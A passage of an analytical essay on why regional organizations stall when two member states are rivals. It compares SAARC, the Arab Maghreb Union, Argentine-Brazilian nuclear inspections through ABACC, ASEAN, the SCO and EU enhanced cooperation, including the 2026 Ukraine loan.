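In April 2025 an attack at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, set off another crisis, and India and Pakistan fought in May. SAARC remained largely silent. Shah (2025), in *Muted mandate*, blames this on SAARC's ban on contentious subjects, its lack of a mediation procedure, and a decision rule that requires both India and Pakistan to agree. In December 2025 Dawn's *Saarc at 40* (2025) described relations between the two countries as at a historic low and a revival of SAARC as a remote prospect.

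Other members have kept asking for a summit. In July 2026 the Maldivian president, Mohamed Muizzu, offered to mediate, The Pioneer reported. On 21 October, standing beside Pakistan's prime minister in Islamabad, he called for a summit as soon as possible, according to The Kathmandu Post. Bangladesh, which stayed away in 2016, has also shown interest in reviving the organization. But India has not changed its position, so a summit is no closer despite the growing support.

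Afghanistan is another obstacle. According to Nepal News, SAARC's members had not recognized the Taliban government as of December 2025, so they might disagree about who should take the Afghan seat even if India and Pakistan were ready to meet.

SAARC's technical bodies still work on areas including agriculture, energy, health and disaster management. Madhu Raman Acharya, a former foreign secretary of Nepal, told Nepal News that they work well but cannot set the organization's direction without summits. Leaders have sometimes used SAARC in an emergency. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, held talks with the other leaders and proposed joint health measures. The Annapurna Express' *A decade of SAARC's inertia* describes this response but complains that SAARC did nothing during devastating floods in Sri Lanka. Chatham House's *How regionalism can be revived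 in South Asia* (2026) concludes that regional cooperation need not depend solely on reviving SAARC's high-level meetings, and that cooperation elsewhere could build trust for more sensitive subjects.

### Trade that both countries avoid

Under the South Asian Free Trade Area (SAFTA), which SAARC's members launched in 2006, each member keeps a list of products that it exempts from tariff cuts. Desai found that these lists covered more than half of existing trade and that no binding rule required members to shorten them by a set date. SAFTA also left out services and investment. A 2009 estimate put the additional trade the agreement had generated at less than $300 million.

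Trade among SAARC's members was about 5 percent of their total trade when Desai wrote in 2010, and *Saarc at 40* gives about the same figure for 2025. IDSA puts the equivalent share at 35 percent in East Asia and 60 percent in Europe. SAARC's low share does not by itself show the effect of rivalry, because poor countries that produce similar goods may have little to sell each other.

Desai reports several price comparisons between India and Pakistan, which are better evidence. Pakistan's central bank found in 2005 that, for 32 percent of the types of goods Pakistan exported, India was buying from other countries even though Pakistan's unit prices were lower. Pakistan was doing the same with nearly half of India's export products, which cost it $400 million to $900 million a year. A 2007 Indian study found that India imported 45 of Pakistan's top 50 exports from the rest of the world but not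 from Pakistan. Overall, the two countries traded only about a tenth as much as they could have.

Both countries were in effect paying more to avoid buying from each other, as one would expect of governments with a high k. Rivalry may not be the whole explanation. The barriers also protect companies from new competition, and some of the cheaper goods may have been lower quality. But India's trade and investment with Sri Lanka grew considerably after the two concluded a free trade agreement in 1999, so South Asian neighbors can trade more when their governments allow it.

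### Why banning the dispute did not protect the agenda

The founders hoped that SAARC could do useful work while India and Pakistan continued to quarrel elsewhere. But the ban on bilateral disputes only limits what delegates may discuss at meetings, and it cannot stop a government from staying away over such a dispute. The lawyer in *Killing Saarc* argues that making the settlement of a bilateral dispute a condition for holding the summit violates the ban, but both governments have set conditions for cooperation. India wants an end to cross-border terrorism, and according to IDSA, Pakistan has insisted on a settlement over Kashmir before closer regional cooperation.

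The Kashmir dispute also affects subjects that the charter allows. Trade produces revenue that can pay for an army, and electricity lines make one country dependent on another. Taking Kashmir off the agenda does not lower k, each government's sensitivity to relative gains, on the subjects that remain.

The ban also made SAARC less valuable to its members. Desai argues that most of them cared most about security and Indian dominance, and that excluding these subjects confined SAARC to economic cooperation. India and Pakistan therefore had little to lose from blocking SAARC. They also could not use it to trade a concession on tariffs for one on Kashmir or terrorism, because a SAARC text could include only the tariff concession.

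Still, India and Pakistan would probably not have joined without the ban, and it would be hard to remove now because amending the charter requires unanimity. When IDSA reviewed the members' positions, around 2018, Pakistan wanted to amend the charter so that SAARC could discuss bilateral security issues. Sri Lanka agreed, but India and Bangladesh were opposed.

### The Indian and Pakistani accounts of who blocks

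India blames Pakistan for hindering SAARC. In July 2026, an Indian foreign ministry spokesman responded to Muizzu's offer to mediate by saying that everyone in South Asia knew which country had hindered the organization (IANS, *Everyone aware of country responsible for stymying SAARC*, 2026). India objects partly to terrorism and partly to Pakistan's conduct inside SAARC. IDSA reports the Indian view that Pakistan has a history of obstructing major initiatives, including road links and a regional satellite. It adds that 22 years after India gave Pakistan most-favored-nation status, meaning tariffs no higher than those on other countries' goods, Pakistan had not done the same for India.

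*The SAARC question* (2026), an editorial in Pakistan's Express Tribune, attributes the organization's dormancy "almost entirely" to India's foreign policy and cites the 2016 boycott. Pakistan also says it left the satellite project because India was unwilling to develop it jointly. Its ambassador to Nepal told Nepal News that Pakistan is ready to host the summit once all members agree to come.

The two accounts mostly concern different periods. *Saarc at 40*, also a Pakistani editorial, concedes that hawks in Pakistan once vetoed moves to improve relations with India, but says that India has done the blocking for many years since. The concession is credible because it goes against Pakistan's case. The claim about India fits the record since 2016, but the editorial offers no evidence for its further accusation that India engineered the other three withdrawals. India's charge of terrorism,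 if true, explains why India blocks, but India is still the government now preventing a summit.

Which of two rival members blocks an organization can change as their alternatives to it change. India's trade with ASEAN's members, China, Japan and South Korea grew from about 17 percent of its total trade in 2000 to 27 percent in 2007, according to Desai, while the share with SAARC rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. India has since turned to BIMSTEC, a group of states around the Bay of Bengal that does not include Pakistan. With these alternatives, India can leave SAARC idle without losing much.

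### India's weight as a separate cause

Some of SAARC's difficulties would remain even if Pakistan left. In 2012 India had 73 percent of the region's population and about 81 percent of its economic output, according to Reza. Nepal depends on India for access to the sea, and nearly all of Bangladesh's land border is with India. Such neighbors may turn down a profitable deal because it would make them more dependent on India, even if they do not see India as a rival.

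Desai gives two examples of stalled cooperation that India and Pakistan's rivalry does not explain. Nepal has the potential to produce more than 70,000 megawatts of hydropower and India is short of electricity, but in several decades the two had jointly developed less than 700 megawatts. Indian companies had been discussing investments in gas-based industries with Bangladesh since 1975 without reaching an agreement.

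India has its own reasons to prefer other arrangements. In the Nepali commentary *Why Delhi drags feet on SAARC*, Kharel (2026) argues that India was never enthusiastic about a regional body in which all members had an equal say. Under SAARC's rules the Maldives can veto an Indian proposal, whereas in talks between the two governments India's size gives it the advantage. By 2010 India had free trade agreements with every SAARC member except Bangladesh and Pakistan. Desai notes that these agreements gave Bhutan, the Maldives and Sri Lanka better access to the Indian market than SAFTA did, so those countries had little interest in using SAFTA.

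A dominant member does not always have this effect. Reza recounts that Indonesia's president, Suharto, once told Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, that ASEAN had succeeded because Indonesia "deliberately played a very docile role". Zia repeated the remark to India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, without adding that India should do the same. India would find the example harder to follow, because Indonesia is much less dominant in its region and has no rival neighbor like Pakistan.

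The difference in size also makes the rivalry harder to manage, because a deal that is equal by one measure leaves one country behind by another. At 2012 values, a deal that raised each country's output by 1 percent would have given India $18.6 billion and Pakistan $2.3 billion. If Pakistan counted in dollars, it would refuse at a k of 0.5. A deal worth $10 billion to each would have raised output by 4.4 percent in Pakistan but only 0.5 percent in India. If India counted in percentages, it would refuse at the same k.

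### Algeria, Morocco and the Arab Maghreb Union

The Arab Maghreb Union helps separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of a dominant member. Its two leading members are Algeria and Morocco, and Algeria's economy is less than twice the size of Morocco's. The other members are Libya, Mauritania and Tunisia. Under the treaty the five states signed in Marrakesh in 1989, only the council of heads of state can make decisions, and its decisions must be unanimous.

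The rivals' main dispute is over Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony. Morocco claims the territory and controls most of it, while Algeria supports and hosts the Polisario Front, which wants independence. The union's heads of state have not held a summit since April 1994. That August, gunmen killed two tourists at a hotel in Marrakesh. Morocco suspected Algerian involvement and began requiring visas for Algerians, and Algeria responded by closing the land border. In 1995 Morocco asked for a freeze on the union's work because of Algeria's position on Western Sahara.

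The revival attempts of 2001 and 2012 did not bring the leaders back together, and relations later worsened. Algeria broke off diplomatic relations with Morocco in August 2021. Two months later it let the contract expire for a pipeline that carried gas through Morocco to Spain. Morocco had received gas and transit fees from the pipeline. Algeria could send gas to Spain through another pipeline, so it lost relatively little by cutting Morocco off. In April 2024 the leaders of Algeria, Libya and Tunisia met in Tunis without Morocco or Mauritania.

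The Arab Maghreb Union stalled without a member as dominant as India, so a rivalry between two leading members can be enough to stop an organization that requires unanimity. Unlike SAARC's charter, the union's treaty does not ban discussion of disputes. It also forbids members to allow activities on their territory that threaten another member's security, which gave Morocco a legal argument against Algeria's support for the Polisario Front but no way to enforce the rule. Amending SAARC's charter to allow discussion of Kashmir would therefore probably not be enough to revive the organization.

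The Maghreb union's treaty made the damage worse by reserving all decisions for the heads of state. SAARC's officials can continue technical work that their governments have already approved, but the Maghreb union can decide nothing new until the king of Morocco and the president of Algeria are willing to meet. Even bitter rivals sometimes attend the same summit, as Modi and Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, did at the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2025, less than four months after their countries had been fighting.

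## When rivals have cooperated inside a shared organization

Rivalry does not always lead to deadlock. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear facilities since the early 1990s, and Indonesia and Malaysia helped found ASEAN a year after they stopped fighting each other. India and Pakistan no longer meet at SAARC summits, but both still attend the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, though they agree on little there. Comparing these cases with the stalled organizations suggests why the outcomes differ.

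### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil competed for influence in South America for much of the twentieth century. By the 1970s both were developing nuclear technology outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections. Their worst dispute was over Itaipu, a dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building upstream of Argentina on the Paraná River.

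The presidents of Argentina and Brazil tried to improve relations at a summit in 1972 and failed. In *A False Start on the Road to Mercosur*, Darnton finds that existing theories of international relations explain this failure poorly. Military rule alone doesn't explain it, because both countries still had military governments in 1979, when relations did improve. By then Argentina had nearly gone to war with Chile and had good reason to want a quiet border with Brazil. In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled the dispute over the dam. The political scientist Charles Kupchan also dates the start of the peace to that year in his talk *How Enemies Become Friends* (Carnegie Council, 2010).

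Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980 but carried out only the parts on radiation protection and safety. Each then gave the other new grounds for suspicion. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and in 1986 the Brazilian press revealed deep shafts at Cachimbo, a military site that looked suitable for a nuclear test. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* credits the civilian presidents of the mid-1980s, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, with choosing to trust each other instead of competing harder. They issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy in 1985. Brazilians visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentines visited Brazil's plant at Aramar in 1988, according to a chronology by NTI, a nonproliferation organization.

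Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other's nuclear facilities before any treaty required it. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian nuclear official who helped design the inspections, described the sequence in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, from around 1996. In July 1990 the two governments asked their experts for a common system of accounting for nuclear material. The experts expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's facilities, without a new organization. In January 1991 the countries exchanged lists of their facilities and material and started inspecting. They signed a treaty that July to create the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). In December they and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs worldwide.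 Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1995, and Brazil in 1998.

This order is understandable. Both governments had long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. Their agreement with each other gave neither a privilege the other lacked.

Researchers disagree about how much suspicion the two countries had to overcome. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that their political rivalry never became a nuclear one, partly because of personal ties between scientists and officials in the two programs. But Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge write that each country doubted that the other's program was peaceful. People who took part in a success may remember less suspicion than there was, but it is hard to imagine governments that expected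 a nuclear attack exchanging the visits of 1987 and 1988. The case is therefore better evidence that rivals can cooperate on a subject that worries them somewhat than that they can cooperate on the one they fear most.

### Equal shares in the agency

Argentina and Brazil share control of ABACC equally. Under the treaty (United Nations, 1992), each country names two of the four members of the governing commission, and the post of secretary alternates between them every year. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the secretariat has six members from each country and eleven support staff. It calls up inspectors from the two countries' nuclear industries for particular missions. Inspectors from each country inspect only the other country's facilities.

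The treaty contains no voting rule for the commission. Each country has two members, so neither can outvote the other, and the commission could deadlock as easily as SAARC's council of ministers. But while the commission approves the general procedures and a list of inspectors, the secretariat decides whom to send where, without needing approval for each inspection. A government that wanted to stop an inspection would have to turn the inspectors away at the gate, which is much harder to hide than withholding consent in a meeting.

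If one country seriously violates the treaty, the other may suspend or end it, and either may leave with six months' notice. The treaty has no fines or court, so the main penalty for a violator is that it may lose its ability to monitor the other's program. The four-party agreement adds outside pressure because, according to NTI, the IAEA would refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

The inspectors have access to nuclear material on military bases, but they stop inspecting fuel while a submarine is using it. This gap will matter more if Brazil completes its planned nuclear submarine. Marzo also expected both countries to refuse the IAEA access to a factory that made centrifuges but never handled nuclear material.

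### How an inspection works

Marzo's example is an unannounced inspection of a Brazilian enrichment plant on a naval base. ABACC had two planning officers at the time, Marzo and an Argentine colleague. The Argentine would tell Marzo only that an inspection would take place within the next four weeks, and would then organize it alone. Two Argentine inspectors would fly to Rio de Janeiro, prepare for half a day at ABACC's headquarters, fly to São Paulo and drive to the plant. The operator would check their passports against a list of authorized inspectors and could delay them for two hours at most. If no one from Brazil's nuclear authority arrived in time, the inspectors would go in without them.

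ABACC tries to pair an expert in nuclear accounting with someone who has run or designed a plant like the one being inspected. The first concentrates on the records and measurements, and the second is more likely to notice an undeclared change to the equipment. On site, inspectors audit records, count items, measure nuclear material, check seals and cameras, and take samples. In the 1990s, Argentine and Brazilian laboratories analyzed samples from each other's countries. The inspectors write their report in Rio, and the secretariat evaluates it before sending its assessment to the inspected country's nuclear authority. ABACC now conducts its inspections jointly with the IAEA, though each agency must reach its own conclusions.

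In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and another 61 visits to verify facility designs. It found no evidence of a violation. ABACC reports 119 inspections, 98 inspectors and 75 facilities for 2025.

Brazil and Argentina have equal rights in ABACC, but their inspection burdens have differed. In 2024 inspectors spent 387 days at Brazilian facilities and 156 at Argentine ones, partly because Brazil was moving spent fuel into dry storage and ABACC needed someone there almost continuously. A government that saw each day of inspection as a concession to its rival would have objected to this imbalance.

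Marzo also describes an operator who refused to give inspectors information they needed to reach a conclusion about the nuclear material in the plant. ABACC's secretary faxed the four members of the commission, one of whom told the foreign minister of the country concerned. The minister told the president, who ordered the operator to cooperate, and ABACC had the information within a week. Marzo contrasts this with the IAEA, whose board might not meet for three months. But the speed depended on a president who wanted the system to work, and Marzo admitted to not knowing what would happen if relations went bad.

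### Mercosur and the limits of a good start

The same change of policy produced a trade organization. Argentina and Brazil signed twelve commercial protocols in 1986 and a treaty in 1988 that planned a common market within ten years, according to ITCILO, a United Nations training center. Paraguay and Uruguay then joined them, and the four countries founded the Southern Common Market, or Mercosur, on 26 March 1991. Mercosur, like SAARC, needs every member's agreement to make decisions, but that rule did not keep the former rivals from starting an ambitious project.

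Mercosur's founders, including Argentina and Brazil, promised a common market by the end of 1994, but it is still incomplete. Argentina and Brazil promised much less when they created ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, and it carries out its inspection plan every year.

Kupchan studied 20 attempts to end a rivalry, about half of which failed, and found that commercial ties did not explain which succeeded. In many cases trade fell while relations improved. Argentina and Brazil fit this finding, since they settled the dam dispute seven years before they signed the protocols.

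### Indonesia's restraint and the founding of ASEAN

In 1963 Britain's former colonies of Malaya and Singapore joined with two territories on Borneo to form Malaysia. Indonesia's president, Sukarno, called the new country a colonial scheme and sent guerrillas and soldiers across the border. The fighting ended in August 1966, after General Suharto took power from Sukarno. A year later Indonesia and Malaysia founded ASEAN with the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand.

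Kupchan argues that the most important quality in a peacemaker is restraint, a willingness to hold back power and accept limits on its use. Times Higher Education's *How Enemies Become Friends*, a review of Kupchan's book, describes the first step as a concession by the stronger power to the weaker one. Indonesia had about ten times as many people as Malaysia, yet it entered an organization in which Malaysia could block its proposals. Suharto later boasted that Indonesia had played a docile role, which fits this argument, though a president would also want others to see his policy that way. Restraint abroad did not require a mild government at home, since hundreds of thousands of Indonesians died in Suharto's rise to power.

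Indonesia may have been restrained because it was weak. The campaign against Malaysia had failed, the economy was in ruins, and Suharto needed Western aid. Kupchan's account is consistent with this, because in all 20 cases a state that faced more threats than it could handle made the first move. But weakness cannot explain why Indonesia stayed restrained for decades after its economy had recovered.

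Giving smaller members a veto is not enough by itself to produce cooperation. India's neighbors have one in SAARC, and India still prefers to deal with them one at a time.

### India and Pakistan in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is a ten-member security and political group in which China and Russia are the leading powers. India and Pakistan both joined in 2017. India can prevent a SAARC summit by staying away, as it did in 2016. If it stayed away from an SCO summit, however, the other members would meet without it, and India would lose a chance to influence China, Russia and the Central Asian states. Pakistan has the same reason to attend.

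Attending the same meetings has not made it easy for SCO members to agree. Their defense ministers met in Qingdao, China, in June 2025 but failed to adopt a joint statement. India's foreign ministry blamed a lack of consensus on mentioning terrorism, according to Business Recorder's *India says defence gathering in China unable to adopt joint statement* (2025). Dawn's *India rejects SCO document over Pahalgam ‘snub’* reports that India refused to sign because the text left out the April attack at Pahalgam, and calls such a failure rare for the SCO.

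The leaders did better in Tianjin on 1 September. Their declaration condemned the Pahalgam attack and two attacks in Pakistan earlier that year, without blaming either government for any of them. Each rival could therefore point to a similar gain, and China, as host, had a strong interest in a successful summit. But the declaration did not oblige India or Pakistan to do anything about terrorism. A stronger member can bring two rivals to a meeting and help them agree on wording. SAARC's leaders no longer manage that much, though its founders hoped for more.

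### Testing the conditions for cooperation

| Rivals and organization | Change beforehand | Shared pressure | Relative size | Narrow task that each can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil, ABACC | Dam dispute settled in 1979 | Limits on nuclear supplies | Brazil much larger | Yes | Regular inspections |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, ASEAN | New leader ended the fighting in 1966 | Communist movements | Indonesia much larger | No | Slow start, lasting peace |
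| India and Pakistan, SCO | None | Little | India much larger, but weaker than China | No | Attendance, weak joint texts |
| India and Pakistan, SAARC | None | Little | India much larger | No | Stalled |
| Algeria and Morocco, Arab Maghreb Union | Relations restored in 1988, Western Sahara unsettled | Little | Roughly equal | No | Stalled |

Of the four candidate explanations, rough equality fits the cases worst. Algeria and Morocco are the most evenly matched pair, and their organization stalled. Brazil and Argentina cooperated through ABACC even though Brazil had more than four times Argentina's population when it began. Equality in the field the organization covers may matter more. In the mid-1990s ABACC covered 37 nuclear sites in Argentina and 30 in Brazil, so each country had about as much to open to inspection. Rivals can also design an organization to reduce an imbalance. Senegal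 gave Gambia extra seats in their joint parliament, though that union collapsed in 1989.

A shared threat is more promising, but only if the rivals see it the same way. Indonesia and Malaysia both feared communist movements. India and Pakistan both suffer from terrorism, but each accuses the other of supporting it, so the subject divides them. Argentina and Brazil had no common enemy, but their joint nuclear declaration mentions growing problems in obtaining nuclear equipment and materials from abroad.

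In both successful cases, a change of strategy came first. Indonesia needed a new leader to make that change, but in Argentina and Brazil the ruling generals made the first moves. Better relations alone are not enough if the main dispute remains. Argentina and Brazil had settled the dam dispute, and Indonesia had given up its campaign against Malaysia. Algeria and Morocco restored diplomatic relations a year before they founded the Maghreb union, but they left their quarrel over Western Sahara unresolved, and that quarrel later stopped the union's work.

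Rivals can still cooperate without settling everything first. Kupchan found that they often put the hardest issues aside and return to them once they trust each other more. Britain and the United States began with fishing rights and distant borders in the 1890s and dealt with the Panama Canal and Alaska's border later. SAARC's members also put Kashmir aside, but they never returned to it together. With only five cases, it is also easy to find a condition that fits them after the fact.

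A narrow task is the condition for cooperation that depends least on prior friendship. An inspector can count fuel rods without trusting the people who own them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements. In the early 1960s the United States also shared basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from preventing an accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research suitable for cooperation on AI for similar reasons.

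ASEAN began without such a task, so rivals can cooperate without one. But its members had already stopped fighting, and their leaders still did not hold a summit until 1976.

### Whether the organizations caused the peace

The dates suggest that peace came before the shared organizations. Argentina and Brazil had been on better terms for twelve years when they founded ABACC, and Suharto had ended Indonesia's fighting with Malaysia before ASEAN existed. This matches the usual sequence in The American Prospect's summary of Kupchan's book, in which one state makes a concession, the other responds, and formal rules may follow.

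Argentine and Brazilian experts met regularly in the years before the treaty, and these less formal contacts may also have contributed. Nuclear Engineering International argues that the experts helped turn the nuclear rivalry into cooperation by promoting and designing the mutual inspections. The presidents had to approve the meetings, so the experts were not an independent cause, but they gave the presidents a workable plan.

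An organization that did not create a peace may still help to preserve it. Kupchan warns that even a stable peace can break down, and ABACC gives each government fresh evidence every year that the other is not building a bomb. In 2024 ABACC completed all its planned inspections even though the two presidents, Javier Milei and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, were openly hostile to each other. A border war or a secret weapons program would be a much harder test. If relations did collapse, a government that wanted to escape inspection would have to give six months' notice or shut the inspectors out, and either step would warn its neighbor.

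## Going ahead without the member that objects

The inspections between Argentina and Brazil work because both governments want them. When one member of an organization refuses, the others can try to go ahead without it, and governments have found three main ways to do this. They can adopt a commitment together and let some members carry it out later or only in part. Some of them can form a smaller group inside the organization and use its staff and procedures. Or they can leave the objector out by making a separate agreement or setting up a second organization.

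| Arrangement | Example | Who has to consent | What an objector can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later or partial take-up | ASEAN Minus X | Every member, first to the commitment and then to the flexible formula | Block either one |
| Smaller group inside the organization | Enhanced cooperation in the EU | The participants, the Commission, the European Parliament and a qualified majority of all governments | Block any related decision that requires unanimity |
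| Separate agreement or organization | The South Asian road agreement, BIMSTEC | Its own members | Withhold what only it can supply, such as transit across its territory |

### What ASEAN Minus X allows

ASEAN's charter allows the Minus X formula only for implementing economic commitments, so all the members must already have accepted the commitment. The formula can give a reluctant government more time, but the others cannot use it to adopt something that government opposes. They also cannot use it on the South China Sea or Myanmar, because those are not economic commitments. The nine governments that accepted the compromise wording at Phnom Penh in 2012 could not have used the formula to publish a communiqué without Cambodia.

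The formula therefore works better for a member that is unready than for one that is hostile. If Laos needs three more years to set up a customs system, it has no reason to hold back the other ten members. But a government that expects to lose business when its neighbors open their markets first has a reason to block them, and it can do so by refusing to join the consensus.

ASEAN's governments considered going further but kept the formula within the economic field. According to *Extending the ‘ASEAN Minus X’ Formula*, a chapter in a book about the charter, they asked the Eminent Persons Group for ideas and then rejected its proposals for much more radical changes to decision-making. They have not reopened the question since. The list of revisions that ASEAN printed with the charter in January 2026 shows updates only to the annexes.

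The charter leaves one way around the second consensus, because it preserves the decision rules in ASEAN's other agreements. For example, once all the members had accepted a 2003 protocol on trade in services, two or more of them could open a sector to each other without waiting for the rest.

### Enhanced cooperation in the European Union

EU governments can go further, because a group of them can adopt a law that others oppose. The European Union (2020) sets out the procedure, called enhanced cooperation, in its Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union:

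1. At least nine governments send the Commission a request that describes what they want to do.
2. The Commission decides whether to make a proposal. It may decline, but must give its reasons.
3. The European Parliament gives or refuses its consent.
4. All 27 governments vote in the Council on whether to authorize the group. They may do so only as a last resort, when the EU as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable period.
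5. The participants adopt the actual rules. The other governments can attend and speak, but they have no vote.

In most fields the fourth step takes a qualified majority, as the French Senate's *Promoting enhanced cooperation between Member States who desire it* explains. At least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must vote in favor. A single opponent therefore cannot stop the group, but if only nine governments want to take part, at least six others must vote to let them. In foreign policy, authorization requires unanimity. Governments cannot use the procedure in fields where only the EU may legislate, such as the customs union.

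The treaty gives members that stay out several reasons to tolerate the group. Participants pay the group's costs, except for administration, and may not discriminate against other members in trade. Any member can join later if it meets the conditions and accepts the rules already in place. In return, members that stay out must not obstruct the group.

Governments have used the procedure rarely. Bottner (2022) counted five cases, and the loan to Ukraine has since added another.

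| Subject | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which country's law applies to a divorce | 14 at the start | Rules in force |
| A single patent for many countries | 25 | Rules in force |
| Tax on financial transactions | 10 in 2017 | Still in preparation in 2017, four years after authorization |
| Property of international couples | 17 in 2017 | Rules agreed in 2016 |
| Public prosecutor for fraud against the EU budget | 20 in 2017 | Prosecutor's office set up |
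| Loan to Ukraine | 24 | Loan approved in 2026 |

The 2017 figures come from *European integration via flexibility tools* (Kreilinger and Wolfstädter, 2017). The tax shows that a group of willing governments can stall too. These governments may have had a common reason to hesitate, because a tax on trading in only ten countries gives traders a reason to move to the other members, which would gain business by staying out.

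The next case may concern parenthood. In December 2022 the Commission proposed rules under which anyone recognized as a parent in one member state would be recognized as a parent in the others. Family law requires unanimity, which the governments never reached. The justice ministers formally recorded that failure on 4 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Recognition of parenthood* (2026) explains that this opens the way for a smaller group to go ahead. The Brussels Times' *EU nations divided on parenthood rules as 9 states signal own pact* (2026) describes the remaining steps, which start with a request to the Commission. A veto in SAARC or ASEAN normally leaves things as they were, but in the EU it can trigger a procedure that lets the others proceed.

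### The loan to Ukraine and the vote Hungary kept

On 18 December 2025 the EU's leaders agreed that the EU would borrow €90 billion on the markets and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. They also agreed that the loan would not add to the financial obligations of the Czech Republic, Hungary or Slovakia. Two days later the other 24 governments asked the Commission for a proposal, which they received by 23 December. The Parliament consented in January, and on 24 February the Council adopted the regulation establishing the loan.

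The Council of the EU's *Decision authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan for Ukraine* (2026) entitles the three exempt countries to have their EU budget payments adjusted to offset the cost of the loan and any call on the guarantee behind it. A country that joins later must take on its share of the guarantee for the whole loan, including money the EU lent before it joined. A country that waits therefore saves some running costs but still takes on the main risk when it joins.

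The 24 governments could not complete the plan by themselves, because the guarantee exceeded the spending ceilings in the EU's long-term budget, and changing those ceilings requires all 27 governments to agree. In a note of 27 January, the Council of the EU had stated that the loan needed both enhanced cooperation and a unanimous budget amendment. The Council expected Hungary to abstain on the authorization, which passed easily without Hungarian support. But in February Hungary refused to vote for the amendment, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Council of the EU approves two acts for €90bn Ukraine loan* (2026). The European Parliament approved the amendment by 490 votes to 130, according to its *Amending the multiannual financial framework for the years 2021 to 2027*.

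Hungary and Slovakia had both been blocking agreement, but by the time the Council adopted the amendment on 23 April, Ukraine had resumed pumping Russian oil to them, according to The Sofia Globe's *Council of the EU approves 90 billion euro support loan to Ukraine* (2026). The timing suggests that the oil mattered more to Hungary than the cost of the loan, from which it was already exempt. Exempting a member from a proposal can remove its reason to object, but the member can still use its veto to get something else.

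The delay lasted about two months and did little visible harm. *Council finalises €90 billion support loan to Ukraine* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), still listed the first payments as expected in the second quarter of 2026, the EU's original deadline. But a group that uses a common budget or secretariat, or a neighbor's roads, still depends partly on the members it leaves out.

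### The South Asian road agreement

South Asian governments tried a similar approach after SAARC's 2014 summit in Kathmandu, with less help from the organization's rules. At the summit, leaders considered agreements to open roads and railways to each other's traffic and to share electricity. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan refuses to sign three multilateral pacts at SAARC summit* (2014) reports that, according to Indian and Nepali officials, Pakistan declined to sign. An Indian spokesman said that one country, which he did not name, had cited incomplete "internal processes". Modi warned that integration would happen "through Saarc or outside it". On the last day all the members signed the electricity agreement, but the road and rail agreements remained unsigned. The Diplomat's *Once Again, Pakistan Scuttles South Asian Regional Connectivity* (2016) reports that Pakistan again asked for more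 time in March 2016.

Pakistan could also have blocked a SAARC committee of only some members, so India, Bangladesh, Bhutan and Nepal made a road agreement outside SAARC. Their transport ministers signed it in Thimphu, Bhutan's capital, on 15 June 2015, less than seven months after the summit.

The next obstacle was Bhutan. Its lower house approved the agreement in June 2016, with 28 of the 41 members present in favor (BBS, *National Assembly ratifies BBIN transport agreement*, 2016), but the upper house rejected it later that year. In 2017 Bhutan pulled out over environmental concerns but told Bangladesh, India and Nepal that they could continue (The Kathmandu Post, *Four years since signing a crucial transit agreement sees no progress*, 2019). Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the agreement could take effect among those three "without any obligation to Bhutan", and would apply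 to Bhutan if it ratified. Bhutan didn't want the agreement for itself but lost nothing when its neighbors used it, so it stood aside. Pakistan might have been less willing to let the others go ahead with road links that strengthened India.

Regular traffic did not begin even with Bhutan's consent. The governments ran cargo trials from Kolkata through Dhaka to Agartala in 2015 and from Dhaka to Delhi in 2016, and a bus trial from Dhaka to Kathmandu in 2018. According to *BBIN motor vehicle agreement protocol ready* (Giri, 2025), the text of the protocol that would govern permits, fees, insurance and vehicle tracking was not ready until April 2025. India had just withdrawn an arrangement that let Bangladeshi exports reach other countries through Indian ports and airports. Nepali transport companies also feared Indian competition, border agencies coordinated poorly, and some crossings lacked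 laboratories to test goods.

None of these problems involves Pakistan, and they had not disappeared by October 2026, when Bangladesh pressed India at talks in Delhi to lift its curbs on land trade (*Bangladesh presses India to lift land trade curbs at Delhi trade talks*, 2026). In the same week, Nepal and India were setting up a joint task force on permits for private vehicles (*Nepal, India move to digitise cross-border vehicle permits*, The Kathmandu Post, 2026). The number of countries working together had fallen from eight to four, then to three, and in this case to two.

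Electricity has gone a little better. Nepal sold power to Bangladesh through the Indian grid for one day in 2024 and for a full season, from mid-June to mid-November, in 2025. Sales resumed in 2026, again at 40 megawatts. Bangladesh Sun's *Trilateral energy boost as Nepal resumes hydropower supply to Bangladesh via India* quotes Nepal's ambassador to Dhaka, who called this "absolutely nothing" next to Bangladesh's needs but still a milestone. Nepal and Bangladesh have agreed on another 20 megawatts and are waiting for India's approval. Pakistan can't veto a deal made outside SAARC, but India can still block this one because the power has to cross its territory.

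### A satellite that needed no agreement

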